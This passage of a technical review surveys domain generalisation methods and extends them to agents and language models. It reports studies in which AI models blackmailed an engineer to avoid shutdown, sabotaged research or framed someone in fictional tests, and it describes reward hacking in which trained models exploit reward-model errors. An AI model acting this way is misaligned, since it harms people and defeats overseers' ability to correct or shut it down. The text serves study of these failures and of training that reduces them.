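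Some of the benchmarks also overlap with web data. In the *ERM++* paper, Teterwak and colleagues took 200 images from each dataset and searched LAION for copies. They found approximate duplicates for 9% of the images from PACS, 8% from Office-Home and 7.5% from DomainNet. They found none for TerraIncognita, VLCS, the tissue patches of Camelyon17 or the satellite images of FMoW.

### Where pretraining is weak

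A similar image in the pretraining data helps only if the model learned to connect it with the right label. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured this connection before fine-tuning. CLIP converts an image $I$ and a caption $T$, such as "a photo of a dog", into two lists of numbers, $f_I(I)$ and $f_T(T)$. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between them:

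$$\text{alignment}(I,T)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),\,f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}.$$

This score predicted the accuracy of fine-tuned models on target images much better than similarity to the nearest pretraining image did. Accuracy was close to zero for some of the lowest scores and nearly perfect for high ones.

The team then divided the target images of five DomainBed datasets into an aligned and a misaligned group. They discarded scores below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the label often appeared as text in the picture. They put the boundary at 0.21, the point where accuracy began to rise steeply. The average accuracies were:

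| Model | Aligned images | Misaligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| Weight averaging along one run | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalise. The table supports a milder version of this. CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on misaligned images, but the model trained on the target also loses 15.2 points, so about half of CLIPood's drop may reflect harder images, for example because the objects in them tend to be smaller. CLIPood also beats untouched CLIP by nine points on misaligned images, so training on the sources does help.

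ERM made CLIP worse on both groups, so a specialised method's apparent gain over ERM comes partly from avoiding this damage. The amount of damage depends on how the experimenters fine-tune. Over all the images, ERM averaged 65.5% here, but it averaged 75.6% in Ding's experiments with CLIP on the same five datasets. This ten-point difference is larger than most of the gains that papers report over ERM.

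In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the value of pretraining depended heavily on the task. A large CLIP model with no training on the source domains scored 91.1% on actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, 20 points above the best specialised method and close to the score of a model trained on the target. On kitchen actions it scored 33.0%, and the best general-purpose model tested scored 39.7%, both far below ERM's 59.8%. These models also can't process vibration signals directly, so they can't readily replace training on motor faults.

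Contamination can't explain every benefit of stronger pretraining, however. The search found no copies of Camelyon17's tissue patches in LAION, and without fine-tuning CLIP scored 55.3% on this two-class task, barely better than chance. After training on the source hospitals, ERM++ scored 89.4% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, 93.7% with CLIP and 95.9% with DINOv2, a model pretrained on 142 million images without captions or labels. Some of the gain may come from architecture, since the two larger models use a different one from the ResNet-50.

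### What the three routes can still add

Augmentation is the method most likely to improve a strong pretrained model, because engineers can use it to supply knowledge that neither the web nor the source data contains. Targeted augmentation still improved fine-tuned CLIP by one to two points on tissue and camera-trap images. Its gains were larger on smaller networks, but those results come from its inventors' own experiments, although these did give each method equal tuning. None of the benchmark studies above tested targeted edits or randomised simulators.

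Generic style mixing has held up less well. In the paper that introduced it, MixStyle raised accuracy on PACS by about four points from a baseline of 79.5%. In the DomainBed results that Yeom and colleagues list for a ResNet-50, ERM scores 85.5% on PACS and MixStyle 85.2%. On Office-Home, MixStyle scores six points below ERM.

For meta-learning, the most informative recent result comes from Yeom and colleagues' own method, RC-ALIGN. It holds out one source domain at each step, as MLDG does. In the virtual step, it also pulls the features of each example towards the average features of the same class in other domains, and it blends the network's internal features as mixup blends images. It averaged 73.0% on four DomainBed datasets, compared with 72.0% for SWAD, 69.2% for MLDG and 68.9% for ERM. On VLCS, Yeom and colleagues tested its parts:

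| Training | Average accuracy on VLCS |
|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% |
| MLDG | 77.2% |
| ERM with feature alignment | 79.6% |
| Feature alignment and meta-learning | 80.2% |
| Feature alignment, meta-learning and mixup (RC-ALIGN) | 81.0% |

Feature alignment accounts for 2.1 of the 3.5 points gained over ERM. Meta-learning adds 0.6 and mixup 0.8, but these results come from one dataset and have no reported uncertainty. Both methods may be more useful as small additions to another method than as replacements for ERM.

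*ERM++* tested per-domain submodels more directly. Teterwak and colleagues trained a network on all the sources, then trained one specialist per source domain and averaged the specialists' weights. This beat ERM by about two points, but averaging the general network's weights over the course of its own training did about two points better still. They suggest that each domain had too little data. An engineer who can pool the data should therefore first try weight averaging on a single model trained on all of it. If the data can't be pooled, the combined submodels should be compared with the best model trained on any one source.

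## When a misleading cue reverses: the case for invariant learning

Most of the benchmarks so far change what the inputs look like. Colored MNIST, the dataset of red and green digits, instead reverses the correlation between colour and label in the target domain. The test is artificial, but simple enough that one can calculate what each method should learn and compare that with its score.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built the dataset in three steps:

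1. Give the digits 0–4 the label 0 and the digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape predicts the label 75% of the time.
3. Colour each digit to match its label (red for 1, green for 0) with a probability that depends on the domain: 90% in one source, 80% in the other and 10% in the target.

Colour is therefore the better cue in both sources and a terrible one in the target.

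### What each route does with colour

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two numbers, $s$ for shape and $c$ for colour. Both are $+1$ or $-1$, like the label $y$. With squared error, the best predictor on the pooled sources is approximately

$$f(s,c)=0.29\,s+0.60\,c.$$

When the two cues disagree, the predictor follows colour, so it is right 85% of the time in the sources and 10% of the time in the target.

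Mixup doesn't change this, since blending leaves a linear model's weights the same, even when the two parents come from different source domains.

MLDG's reward also favours colour, because colour helps in both groups of source domains. For a linear model starting from zero, colour contributes 0.48 to the dot product of the two gradients and shape contributes 0.25. Near the pooled solution, the best weight for colour differs slightly between domains, and there the reward pushes towards shape. But the push is only about 0.009 times the length of the virtual step, which is far too weak to change the outcome.

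Per-domain submodels do no better. Colour is right 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. Each submodel therefore follows colour whenever the two cues disagree. Any weighted average of the submodels does the same, so it is wrong about 90% of the time in the target domain.

Random recolouring solves the task, but the engineer has to know that colour is the misleading cue. Recolouring removes the link between colour and label, so the model can use only shape, which is right 75% of the time in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues came close to this with a model trained on greyscale images, which scored 73.0% on the target.

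A small amount of this knowledge may be enough. *GRIT* (2025) uses 256 pairs of training images, each showing the same digit in both colours with the same label. Someone still has to supply these pairs, which provide the information that colour doesn't matter.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other, which is a clue that it is unreliable. Pooling the data discards this clue. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the domains separate and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

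Let $\Phi$ be a function that turns an input into features, $w$ a classifier that uses those features, and $R^e$ the risk in source domain $e$. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best in every source domain, given the features. If $\Phi$ keeps only colour, the best weight on it is 0.8 in the first source and 0.6 in the second, so no classifier is best in both. If $\Phi$ keeps only shape, the best weight is 0.5 in both. The constraint therefore rules out colour and allows shape. Features that contain no information would also satisfy it, but they predict badly, so minimising the risk rules them out.

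IRM does not need a source domain in which the colour cue reverses. Kamath and colleagues prove that, in the two-number version, exact IRM can identify the invariant predictors from any two source domains where colour predicts the label with different accuracy. But if colour were right 85% of the time in both, it would look as stable as shape, and IRM would use it just as ERM does.

The constraint contains an optimisation problem for every domain, which makes it hard to solve with a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. Their practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier to a multiplication by 1 and minimises

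$$\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The gradient measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in that domain. The predictor $0.7\,c$ uses only colour. With squared error, scaling it up would lower the loss in the first source, where the gradient is $-0.07$, and scaling it down would lower the loss in the second, where the gradient is $0.07$. For the predictor $0.5\,s$, both gradients are zero.

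The weight $\lambda$ on the invariance penalty has to be large. Summed over the two sources, the pooled predictor has a loss of about 0.44 and a penalty of 0.0036, whereas the shape predictor has a loss of 0.75 and no penalty. The shape predictor therefore has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 87.

Arjovsky and colleagues reported these accuracies for small networks trained on the images:

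| Training | Sources | Reversed domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of the greyscale model without anyone identifying colour as the problem. But its comparison with ERM was uneven. Kamath and colleagues point out that the IRM team chose IRM's settings partly by target accuracy, which is oracle selection, and ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues gave both methods random settings, IRM still had a clearly lower target loss than ERM. But when they chose among those IRM networks by source performance, the selected model had a higher target loss than a model that always predicts zero.

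### What the average hides

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included IRM in their comparison and held out each of the three domains in turn. The columns below show how often colour matches the label in the held-out domain:

| Settings chosen on | Method | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| | Inter-domain mixup | 72.4% | 73.3% | 10.0% | 51.9% |
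| | MLDG | 71.4% | 73.3% | 10.0% | 51.6% |
| | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Target data (oracle) | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| | Inter-domain mixup | 72.6% | 73.7% | 28.8% | 58.4% |
| | MLDG | 71.2% | 73.6% | 30.4% | 58.4% |
| | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

The individual scores average 52%, about what guessing would give, but none of them is near 50%. In the first two columns, the reversed domain is in the training data. Colour then matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples, so even ERM learns to use shape. Those two tests are therefore easy for every method, which leaves the third as the only hard one.

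When its settings are chosen on source data, IRM fails the hard test as completely as ERM does. A classifier that uses colour can reach 85% accuracy on held-back source images, while one that uses shape can reach only 75%, so choosing settings by source accuracy selects the runs in which the invariance penalty had the least effect. This selection rule suits a target that resembles the sources, but IRM is designed for one in which the strength of the colour cue changes again. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) finds the same problem with a newer method, whose error on source data poorly predicted its error on the reversed domain.

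Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation doesn't help either. With it, ERM averages 34.2% and IRM 36.3%, and both score 10.0% on the reversed domain. ERM also falls to about 46% on the easier test domains. A likely reason is that each validation network trains on only one domain. If the remaining sources are the 80% domain and the reversed one, a network trained on either relies on colour and fails on the other. A network that has learned nothing does better, at 50%, so the method selects settings under which networks barely learn.

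Oracle selection shows that IRM can find the right solution when the other methods can't. ERM's 30% is below the 50% that guessing would score, so it isn't evidence that ERM learned shape. But without target data, a user can't tell which IRM network is the one that scored 65.2%.

### More misleading features than domains

Colored MNIST has only one misleading feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model with several. Its invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every domain, while the average value of each misleading feature varies between domains. They assume unlimited data from each domain, so the results reflect IRM's objective rather than a shortage of examples.

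Suppose both the digit and its background are coloured, and both colours are misleading. In examples with label $+1$, the two features have these average values, and in examples with label $-1$ they have the opposite ones:

| Domain | Digit colour | Background colour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second source | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Target | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Each colour's strength differs between the sources, so the constraint rules out using either colour alone. But the sum of the two has the same relation to the label in both sources (if the features have equal variance), so the constraint allows it, and IRM will use it because it lowers the training loss. In the target, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third source with averages of 2 and 1 would let the constraint rule out the sum, because the sum would average 3 there, unlike in the first two sources.

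Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, linear IRM finds the best invariant predictor when $E>d$, where $E$ is the number of source domains and $d$ is the number of misleading features. When $E\le d$ and the domains' averages are linearly independent, the solution relies on misleading features. Colored MNIST satisfies $E>d$, with two sources and one misleading feature. Photographs surely don't, since most benchmarks have three to five source domains and a photograph can have many misleading features.

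Similar domains also help less than varied ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use $\gamma$ to measure how much the domains differ in their misleading features. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are invariant. In one class of linear models, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples it. The domains must also vary in every misleading direction, which the two sources in the table above do not.

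Computing time can also be an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two source domains in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a search problem they assume is hard. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that ordinary image datasets are this difficult.

### When the penalty misses the problem

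Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether their practical penalty would always find the same predictor as the exact constraint. Kamath and colleagues show that it doesn't. In their counterexample, shape is right 90% of the time, and colour is right 80% of the time in one source, 75% in the other and 10% in the target. With squared error, the solutions are:

| Method | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss in the target |
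|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, very large $\lambda$ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM relies on colour more than ERM does. Its penalty measures only whether scaling the whole prediction would reduce the loss, and with this combination of weights it wouldn't, however strong or weak colour is. Adding more source domains with similar colour strengths therefore doesn't help. Such a combination exists only if shape predicts the label correctly more than about 85% of the time, so the original Colored MNIST, where shape is correct 75% of the time, doesn't have this problem.

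The damage in this example is limited because all three predictors give shape more weight than colour, so they make the same decision on every image and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images made to this recipe, IRM no longer had an advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same loss on the target.

Neural networks can evade the penalty in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that does not use the misleading features where the training data are dense but uses them everywhere else. As the number of misleading features grows, the share of training examples on which the predictor uses them shrinks exponentially, and the penalty becomes tiny. But in a domain far enough from the sources, the predictor behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the misleading features reverse there, its accuracy can be close to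 zero.

The proof shows that such a predictor exists and that it scores nearly the same on the objective as the right one, but not that training would find it. The construction also needs a target whose misleading features lie outside the range of the sources. In Colored MNIST the target has the same two colours as the sources, so a network can't treat them as unfamiliar.

With limited data, even invariant features seem to vary slightly between sources. Kamath and colleagues imitated this sampling error by making shape predict the label correctly 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the time in three sources instead of 75% in each, along with equally small changes to colour. IRM learned to use shape with the exact figures, but with the altered ones, enforcing the penalty strictly gave a predictor that always outputs zero. A finite $\lambda$ can allow for such differences, but nobody has a principled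 way to choose it.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tested small samples of 5,000 images from each source. ERM scored 27.2% on the reversed colours, and IRM scored lower. The paper attributes IRM's low score to the kind of invariance it enforces, which requires the label to have the same distribution given the features in every domain. The alternative is to require the features to have the same distribution given the label, which suits data in which the label causes the features. The paper's own method uses the data to determine which of the two to enforce. It scored 45.2%, which is 18 points above ERM but still worse than guessing.

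### Geometric skews and the information bottleneck

A model can also rely on colour even when shape alone would classify every training example correctly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) traces one cause, which it calls a geometric skew, to the size of the weights a classifier needs. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 training images. A classifier that uses only shape has to separate all 1,000 images, and the weights it needs grow with the number of images. If it also uses colour, it can classify the 900 by colour, and the weights on shape need only be large enough to correct the other 100. The classifier that uses both has smaller weights overall, and training often ends with the smallest weights that fit the data.

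The invariant information bottleneck (IIB), the method of Li and colleagues, tries to exclude both skews and combinations like the sum of two colours. It adds a preference for features that retain as little of the input as possible. For input $X$, label $Y$, domain $D$ and features $Z=\Phi(X)$, it maximises

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\,I(Y;D\mid Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards features that predict the label. The second penalises features if also knowing the domain would improve the prediction, as it would with colour. The third penalises any information the features retain about the input.

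To estimate the second term, IIB trains two classifiers on the same features and gives only one of them each example's domain as an extra input. If that classifier has a lower loss, the features aren't invariant. Unlike IRMv1's penalty, this check also works for nonlinear classifiers.

Li and colleagues tested IIB on two datasets with built-in skews. The first is a ten-class relative of Colored MNIST in which each digit has its own colour. The colour matches the digit in every image from one source and in at least 90% of images from the other, and is random in the target. The second adds coloured lines to CIFAR-10 photographs so that they partly predict the class, then removes them in the target. The accuracies on the target were:

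| Method | Coloured digits | Photographs with lines |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.2% | 65.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| ERM with an information bottleneck | 58.5% | 69.7% |
| IRM with an information bottleneck | 71.8% | 65.8% |
| IIB | 74.2% | 71.0% |

IIB scored highest on both datasets, but its lead over bottlenecked IRM on the digits is smaller than IIB's reported uncertainty of 4.8 points. Adding the bottleneck alone helped ERM as much as switching to IRM did. This is surprising because a digit's colour takes much less information to store than its shape. Li and colleagues also removed each of IIB's two penalties in turn, but the paper lists the same target accuracies for both datasets, so at least one set is probably wrong.

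Random colours are an easier test than reversed ones, because a model that still relies slightly on colour loses only a little accuracy. On the standard Colored MNIST, with leave-one-domain-out selection, IIB averaged 39.9%, IRM 40.3% and ERM 36.7%. IIB no longer had an advantage over IRM, and all three averages were worse than random guessing.

### What each family assumes

Both families assume that some relation between input and label will survive the change of domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that no one can test such an assumption in advance. The methods differ in how they find out which relation that is:

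| Method | What identifies the misleading cue | What the sources must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted augmentation | A person's knowledge | Examples that a program can edit; one domain can be enough |
| MLDG | Harm to a held-out source | A domain in which the cue fails |
| IRM and IIB | A change in the cue's strength | Domains in which the strength differs, and a record of which example came from which |
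| Plain mixup and per-domain submodels | Nothing | Cues that still work in the target |

Invariant learning has weaker data requirements than MLDG, because the cue only has to vary in reliability across training domains, not fail in one of them. It also requires less prior knowledge from the engineer than augmentation does, because it tries to discover unknown invariances rather than enforce known ones, a distinction Arjovsky and colleagues also draw. However, a method that looks for stable relations may also discard useful features that vary by domain, such as the habitat in camera-trap photographs.

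Stability across the source domains doesn't guarantee stability in the target either. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) tested a variant of Colored MNIST in which every domain has its own set of colours. Most algorithms learned features that looked the same across the training domains but were still easy to tell apart in new domains, where the error was usually above 80%.

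On Camelyon17, where hospitals differ mainly in how their slides look, the same team found no sign that invariance helped. Training the whole network with ERM gave 28.7% error on the new hospital. Training only the last layer of a pretrained network gave 7.7% with ERM and 8.1% with IRM. The fixed features still revealed which hospital a slide came from.

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) proposes a method that, unlike IRM, doesn't require the boundaries between training domains to be known. The method learns features in which a distribution-shift detector can't find any shift in the training data. On coloured digits, it gave red and green copies of the same digit almost identical features.

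*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text and creates the domains by varying how strongly misleading cues predict the label. This gives IRM the variation it needs, but someone first has to identify the cues. An engineer who knows the cues could often randomise them directly instead.

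## Do the findings carry over to agents and language models?

Most of the experiments so far asked a model to label a fixed input, whereas agents choose actions that change what they observe next, and language models write open-ended text. A domain can be a level for an agent that plays a game, and may be a task or a kind of conversation for a language model. Randomised simulators have helped robots cope with the real world, but games let researchers test the effect of variety more exactly, because a program can generate as many levels as an experiment needs.

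### How many levels an agent needs

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates every level, including its layout, artwork, and where and when enemies appear. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on the full range of levels the program can produce.

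In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Every agent trained for the same 200 million time steps, so the improvement came from more variety rather than more practice. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help on others.

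In another experiment, agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels. Each agent started at the first level, moved on when it succeeded and went back to the start when it failed. Most agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests with the levels shuffled showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked elsewhere.

The new levels in these tests came from the same generator as the training levels, so they were new draws from a known distribution over domains, which is the case that Blanchard, Lee and Scott's bound covers. Procgen does not test changes that its generator never makes.

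### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. When the team then moved it to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

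They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills work in the new conditions, but it behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. To find out which goal, they made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The part of the agent that estimates future reward had learned something different, since its estimates were highest next to the wall and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

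Varying the levels did not prevent this, because the coin's position never varied. Neither MLDG nor invariant risk minimisation could have solved the problem with these levels alone, because running right worked equally well in all of them.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. This is surprising because an agent that ignored the coin and ran right would have lost little reward in training. If it touched half of the moved coins by accident, it would miss the reward in only about 1% of levels. But the coin predicts the reward in every level, so an agent can do better by learning to seek it. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the misleading colour predicted the noisy labels better than shape did, so occasional examples where colour and label disagreed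 were not enough to make the model rely on shape.

Accidental successes also make the results easy to misread. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better only because it avoided monsters and lava more often.

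The amount of variation an agent needs is hard to predict. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. Letting the cheese appear in a larger area around the corner improved the results, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the area was quite large.

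Designers also have to know which features to vary, as they do with targeted augmentation. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fitted its training, so a designer who cared about the difference would have had to supply examples of lines that weren't yellow or yellow things that weren't lines.

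These agents were small networks playing simple games. Language models start from much broader data, but their training can have similar gaps.

### Teaching from similar and different situations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied one such gap in Anthropic's Claude models. Earlier tests had put models in fictional situations where they could act on their own and reach a goal by unethical means. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team thinks this happened because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, which made acting as an agent in effect an unseen domain.

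The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of artificial examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests. These gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word:

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
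| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples resembled the tests much less than the other examples did. In them, the user faced the dilemma, and the model only had to discuss it rather than act. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data built to resemble the tests.

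The benefit of training on advice also carried over to a separate automated audit, which Kutasov and colleagues ran to look for many kinds of misbehaviour. They report that the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour. They saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The released models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

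Changing the material helped little unless the answers were also rewritten. A model drafted each piece of advice and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Better reasoning had also produced most of the improvement from the test-like dilemmas. One possible explanation is that many rules are compatible with good behaviour in a narrow set of examples, just as running right was compatible with seeking the coin, and an answer that gives reasons rules out more of those rules.

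In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, though the name should have been irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs, so they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

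One of their experiments closely resembles data augmentation. They added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to training conversations that contained harmful requests, without changing the requests themselves. Mixing in the edited conversations made the model improve faster on the agentic tests, even though the tools were never useful for the task. The gain was small but significant. Because the edits changed the tools and the instructions together, the gain may have come from either or both.

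These results come from one company's tests of its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. The team tried many datasets and compared them on the same three tests, which is a mild form of oracle selection. This objection applies less to the separate audit, but the audit also covers a limited set of situations.

Meta-learning could in principle automate this search for training that carries over. MLDG, for example, would use kinds of conversation as its held-out domains. Few studies seem to have tested this approach on language models or large-scale agents, and none of the experiments above used it. MLDG's own tests on simple control tasks were too small to show how it would work with thousands of tasks.

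### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Ensembles have had more direct tests, in the models that score a language model's answers during training. Such a reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another AI model has marked the better one. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption is that

$$P(y_2\text{ is preferred to }y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}.$$

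An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers.

Training a language model against a reward model creates its own domain shift. As the language model changes, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. They also move towards the reward model's errors, because training reinforces answers that the reward model scores too highly. Exploiting these errors is called reward hacking. This differs from using a classifier at a new hospital, where the shift may happen to expose the classifier's weaknesses but isn't driven by them.

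Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent this. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned every model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. These models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time in two of the three tasks.

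The team compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining and ensembles of five that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. In one test, the reward models chose the best of several summaries of posts on the website Reddit. A larger reward model then judged how often the chosen summary beat one written without this selection:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3% |
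| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90% |

Both ensembles helped, but the gain was more than twice as large when the members had different pretraining. When the team used the scores to train a language model, reward hacking was also least common with different pretraining. The judge may have shared some of the reward models' errors because it was trained on the same preference data. A separate language model not trained on those data also rated the ensembles higher, but it detected more reward hacking than the judge did.

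An ensemble of reward models, like an ensemble of per-domain submodels, can correct an error only if its members disagree. Suppose five reward models score a bad answer −1, −1, −1, −1 and 3. The average is −0.2, so the answer doesn't get the high reward that the last model alone would have given it. If all five score it 2, the average, median and minimum are also 2, and a penalty for disagreement subtracts nothing.

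Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that ensemble members shared. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers containing lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original post. In training for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements. The ensembles rewarded these changes because their members did. According to the team, the models extrapolate in the same way when answers are far from the training data, so their agreement there is no sign that they are right.

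### Averaging the weights of reward models

Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averaged their weights into a single model, as DiWA had done for image classifiers. The reward models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model, with different settings, data orders and starting checkpoints. Language models trained with the merged reward model beat one trained with the best single reward model in up to 79.4% of comparisons of their summaries. The AI model that had labelled the training preferences also judged these comparisons, so the result measures how well training achieved the experiment's intended goal, not how much people liked the summaries.

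Reward hacking still occurred. Quality, as measured by a larger reward model, rose and eventually fell. Averaging more models delayed the fall, and going from six models to ten delayed it further without raising the peak. Averaging checkpoints from a single run, which had produced much of the gain for image models, worked less well here.

Ramé and colleagues offer a simplified model of how averaging weights differs from averaging scores. If each run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$, averaging the scores of many runs makes that feature's contribution proportional to $p_j$. Averaging the weights of a two-layer network makes it proportional to $p_j^2$, because both layers have to contain the feature. With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn counts nine times as much as an equally strong one that 30% learn, compared with three times as much in an ordinary ensemble. This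 reduces the influence of what a single run learns by chance. In a test with a quarter of the training labels swapped, the averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did.

They compare this with invariant learning, because averaging keeps what all the runs have in common. But the runs share their training data, and if longer answers tend to be preferred in those data, every run can learn to reward length. Then $p_j=1$, and the feature keeps its full weight after averaging. Agreement between runs is therefore much weaker evidence of invariance than agreement between domains. Weight averaging also requires the runs to share their pretraining, so it can't use differences in pretraining, the kind of diversity that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

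Researchers have since looked for ways to make ensembles diverse with fewer computing resources. According to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025), the members of some ensembles share one network and differ only in their final layer. Ensembles resist reward hacking better when each member has its own small trainable additions throughout the network. Other researchers use mixtures of experts, which usually take more computation to run. *UMM-RM* also warns that a single reward model can inherit systematic biases even when researchers make it more robust.

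### Merging experts into one language model

Specialising by domain has also been tried at large scale. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter language model for businesses. Its developers trained six experts from the same starting model, one each for code, safety, mathematics, multiple languages, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts. They merged the experts by taking a weighted average of their parameters, then trained six new experts from the merged model and merged those too.

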